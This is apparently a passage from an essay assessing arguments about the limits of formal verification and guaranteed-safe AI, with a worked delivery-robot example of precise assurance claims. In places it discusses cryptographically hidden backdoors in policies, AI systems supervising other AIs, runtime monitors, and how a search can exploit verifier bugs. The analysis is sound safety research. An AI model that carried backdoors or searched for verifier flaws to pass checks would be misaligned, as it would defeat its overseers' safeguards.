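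The hardness theorems concern the worst-case policy, which is different from the worst-case input. Yao confuses the two when defending the use of worst-case results on the grounds that a capable AI system searches for edge cases and so turns every deployment into a worst case. An intelligent opponent who chooses the inputs is a good reason to demand a guarantee for every input, but such a guarantee can be easy to prove. The filter that keeps a cart away from the edge of a loading dock works whatever the network proposes, and its proof takes a few lines. Yao's defence applies only if the opponent can also influence the policy, for example by tampering with its training.

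Another of Yao's theorems is meant to show that detecting a cryptographic backdoor in a policy takes exponential effort. But the policy in the proof behaves catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so a tester who tries 20 random inputs has only about a one in a million chance of missing the problem.

Yao also argues that safe policies are too rare to find. There are 2^(2^m) yes-or-no policies on m input bits, so if only one is safe, its share is about 10^(−308) for ten bits. This rarity matters when someone picks policies at random, but a programmer can write a chosen policy directly. For example, "always drive slowly" is one of 2^(2^200) policies for a cart with 200 sensor signals, and it takes one line of code.

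The central argument of Yao's paper is informal. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task. To teach a safety rule by example, they would need examples of every case it covers, which they couldn't produce without the rules they can't write down. The argument fails whenever the safety rule is simpler than the task. Nobody can list the rules for recognising a pallet in a camera image, but "stay at least 0.6 metres from the edge" is short, and a filter can enforce it without any examples. The argument is stronger for rules such as "don't manipulate people", which nobody has stated precisely.

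Gumbau Mezquita considers using one AI system to verify another. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks would miss some failures, while an equally powerful one would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The theorem assumes that every supervisor is a general system that keeps modifying itself, but a proof checker can be a short, fixed program that confirms proofs about far more complex systems, as Rocq did with Claude's 180 million lines. The chain of supervisors can then end with a program that people can inspect. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a system may be safe even if no algorithm can certify that it will stay safe.

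Großmann uses worst-case results to argue only against general guarantees across open-ended deployment conditions. The complexity theorems add little to that argument, because even with fast verification, nobody could say in advance which conditions would arise.

### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

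Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x containing the system's input, its output and the safety rule. A sound formal proof system is one that proves only true statements. Hasan's theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, such a proof system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the rule, and x has complexity greater than n".

To see why, suppose the proof system could prove such a statement for n equal to one billion. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print the x in that statement. The program needs to contain only a description of the proof system and the number one billion. If that takes less than a billion bits, x has a complexity below one billion, so the proved statement is false. Gregory Chaitin published the original argument, about complexity alone, in 1974.

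Hasan's theorem only rules out proving that an interaction is both compliant and highly complex. It doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. Suppose the rule is that a cart's speed must not exceed 1 metre per second. The input is a camera image containing millions of random bits, and the output is 0.5 metres per second. It may be impossible to prove that this interaction has high complexity, but a verifier can prove compliance by comparing 0.5 with 1. Compliance can be proved in the same way for any rule that a program can check, since a record of the check is a proof.

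Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. That can be a good design, but it conflicts with the conclusion it is meant to address. If a verifier could never certify some compliant outputs, those outputs would have no proof the verifier would accept.

### The case for formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

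Their main reason is that test results hold only for conditions like those in the test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A self-driving car may have an excellent record until other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

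"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and counts only the top three levels as strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much a finite search has left unchecked, level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. The paper predicted that AI systems would take over much of the work of writing proofs, and the 2026 proofs about open-source software support this.

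People are difficult to predict exactly, so the world model can instead allow a set of behaviours, such as walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. Specifications can be cautious in the same way, by being stricter than safety requires.

If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. The error rate must also hold for the states that the deployed policy visits. A policy optimised inside a model tends to reach more of the states where the model is too favourable, so an error rate measured on other data may be too low.

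Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, which also makes verification easier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn the model themselves, together with a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites researchers who measured the error of such simplified versions.

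### Objections to the world model

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the programme, counts Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* among the two most substantive critiques. The talk is mainly about what science can model. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that approves a DNA sequence for synthesis only after verifying that the risk of harm is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since the function of much human RNA is still unknown. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

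Formal methods do work in engineering, but usually on only part of the problem. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Their proofs covered the computer's logic, but not the Martian atmosphere, the parachute or the possibility of a faulty transistor.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because a system designing a pathogen has to predict the effects of only one molecule, while a verifier has to be right about every sequence it approves.

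*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (August 2026) proves that when a plan reaches conditions with no nearby data, a certifier that always gives a correct range for the outcome can give a finite range only by assuming some limit on the model's error. Suppose engineers have measured a cart's stopping distance only at 1 metre per second, where it was 0.5 metres. Without further assumptions, the stopping distance at 2 metres per second could be anything. If the engineers assume it changes by at most 0.8 metres for each extra metre per second, it is at most 1.3 metres. More computing power wouldn't narrow that range, but another measurement or a better-justified assumption might.

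Runtime monitoring is useful even when a safety guarantee is real, because the guarantee depends on assumptions, such as how well wheels grip, and a monitor can detect when they fail. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such monitoring pointless, and also dismisses the idea that cautious models can be both sound and useful. Whether they are useful depends on the subject. It is easy to put an upper limit on how fast a person walks, but nobody knows how to put a comparable limit on what an arbitrary molecule does in the body. A verifier would need that biological knowledge even if P = NP.

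Großmann adds that guarantees for individual systems don't automatically extend to groups. Fifty carts that each stop a metre away from people can still together block a fire exit. A proof about the whole fleet would need a model of how the carts interact, and the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of carts.

### Choosing a policy that is easy to verify

There are four common replies to the hardness results, each with a drawback. One is that developers choose which policy to deploy. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building models from operations that developers have already proved aligned, and requiring every run to halt.

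Building policies only from operations that have the safety property avoids Rice's theorem and the coNP-hardness of certification, because the verifier no longer has to handle arbitrary policies. But the property must still hold when the operations are combined. Moving forward one metre may be safe even if doing it twice is not, and barrier conditions solve this problem.

The results about finding policies still apply to a developer who is free to choose any policy, because finding one that stays within two anytime budgets is NP-hard. Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy, which can make it less capable. Hatfield-Dodds supports using formally verified tools but considers them too uncompetitive to replace generally capable AI.

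### Rejecting some safe policies

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an unsafe policy, and complete if it accepts every safe one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and efficient in general. Giving up completeness avoids this limit, as well as those set by Rice's theorem and coNP-hardness. Interval propagation, for example, is fast and sound but incomplete.

Rejecting a safe policy delays the developer but doesn't make an accepted policy any less safe, so Gumbau Mezquita is wrong to dismiss verifiers that reject correct evidence as providing no basis for trust. The dismissal makes more sense in the paper's own setting, where a verifier has access to only a finite number of a policy's outputs, so a sound verifier would have to reject every policy.

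If P ≠ NP, any efficient sound verifier rejects infinitely many safe policies. If it rejected only finitely many, adding them to it as a list would make it exact and keep it efficient, which is impossible under that assumption. The theorem doesn't show whether the rejected policies include any that people want to deploy.

A developer can keep training new candidates until the verifier accepts one. Picking the best of many candidates weakens evidence from test runs, but a valid proof holds however many candidates were tried. The developer can rely on the verifier's acceptance only if the verifier is sound. Real verifiers have bugs, as the 2026 competition showed, and a long search might find a policy that the verifier accepts only because of a bug. An independent proof checker reduces this risk.

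### Tolerating rare failures

Allowing a small failure rate turns certification into a statistical problem, which a developer can solve with test runs. This avoids coNP-hardness, as long as the allowed rate isn't so small that a single input can change the answer. But the developer has to assume a distribution of inputs, and an attacker looking for failures doesn't draw from it.

Rare failures also accumulate with use, as Großmann points out. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with a failure rate of one in a billion fails about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. If decisions were independent, confirming that rate would take roughly 3 billion failure-free decisions, or about 35 days of testing. In practice, successive decisions in the same run are related, so the developer needs many separate runs. Even a successful test doesn't establish whether 31 failures a year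 are acceptable, so a tolerance should be stated together with the expected amount of use.

Tolerance doesn't help with every problem. Finding a near-optimal policy, or certifying that a policy is near-optimal, can be intractable even with a margin of 0.1.

### Relying on typical instances

A reduction from 3-SAT proves that some policies are hard to verify, but it doesn't prove that training produces such policies. SAT solvers and neural-network verifiers often succeed in practice, so the instances that developers care about may be easy. If so, NP-hardness and coNP-hardness matter little for those instances.

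A developer who relies on this assumption doesn't risk false assurance, because any proof a sound verifier finds is valid whether or not the instance was typical. If the assumption is wrong, the verifier will run out of time more often. Each time it does, the developer has no answer and must change the policy, weaken the claim or delay deployment. The competition results support the assumption for some fairly small networks and simple properties, but give little information about much larger systems.

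Cryptographic hardness results are harder to avoid by relying on typical instances, because almost every instance from the distributions they construct is hard. Ordinary training may never produce such instances, but an attacker can. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A developer who relies on typical instances must therefore also know who trained the network and on what data.

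### What an assurance claim should state

These replies succeed under different conditions, so the word "verified" conveys little by itself. A useful claim specifies the property, the inputs it covers, the distribution used for any probabilities, the tolerated failure rate and the assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating such claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. It describes a 99.9% benchmark score as less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

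A safety claim should also include how often its assumptions hold. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example from language models, a certificate about how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The certificate is always sound, but the inequality it depends on held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. A buyer who knew only that the certificate was sound might expect protection in many cases where it gives none.

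Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on pavements. Each robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds, and brakes by at least 2 metres per second every second, so it stops within 0.95 seconds and 0.86 metres. A person walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 1.9 metres in that time. A simple filter that brakes whenever the sensor detects a person within 3 metres therefore stops the robot before contact, whatever its navigation network outputs. To test the sensor, the company records 30,000 randomly sampled encounters with pedestrians, and the sensor detects the person in time in every encounter.

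The company could describe this robot in two ways:

| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "The robot is safe" | The robot is stationary before it touches a person |
| Inputs covered | Not stated | Every output of the navigation network, and every path of a person who approaches from more than 3 metres away |
| Distribution | "Extensive real-world tests" | For the sensor: encounters in daylight on dry pavements in one district |
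| Tolerance | "99.9% of deliveries without incident" | None for the braking rule; for the sensor, at most one miss in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | Not stated | Reaction time and brakes as specified; nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second; the sensor is the one tested |

The weak claim is hard to refute because it doesn't define "safe" or "incident". The strong claim is easy to challenge with a specific case: a jogger at 4 metres per second covers 3.8 metres while the robot stops, so the 3-metre rule isn't enough. The company can extend the range to 5 metres and retest the sensor, or keep the robots away from running routes. The claim doesn't cover rain or darkness, so a monitor should take the robots out of service when either begins.

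The strong claim may still not justify deployment. If 100 robots each meet 100 people a day, one miss in 10,000 encounters means one missed person a day. To show with the same confidence that the fleet misses at most one person a year on average, the company would need about 11 million test encounters without a miss, and a faster algorithm would not reduce that number.
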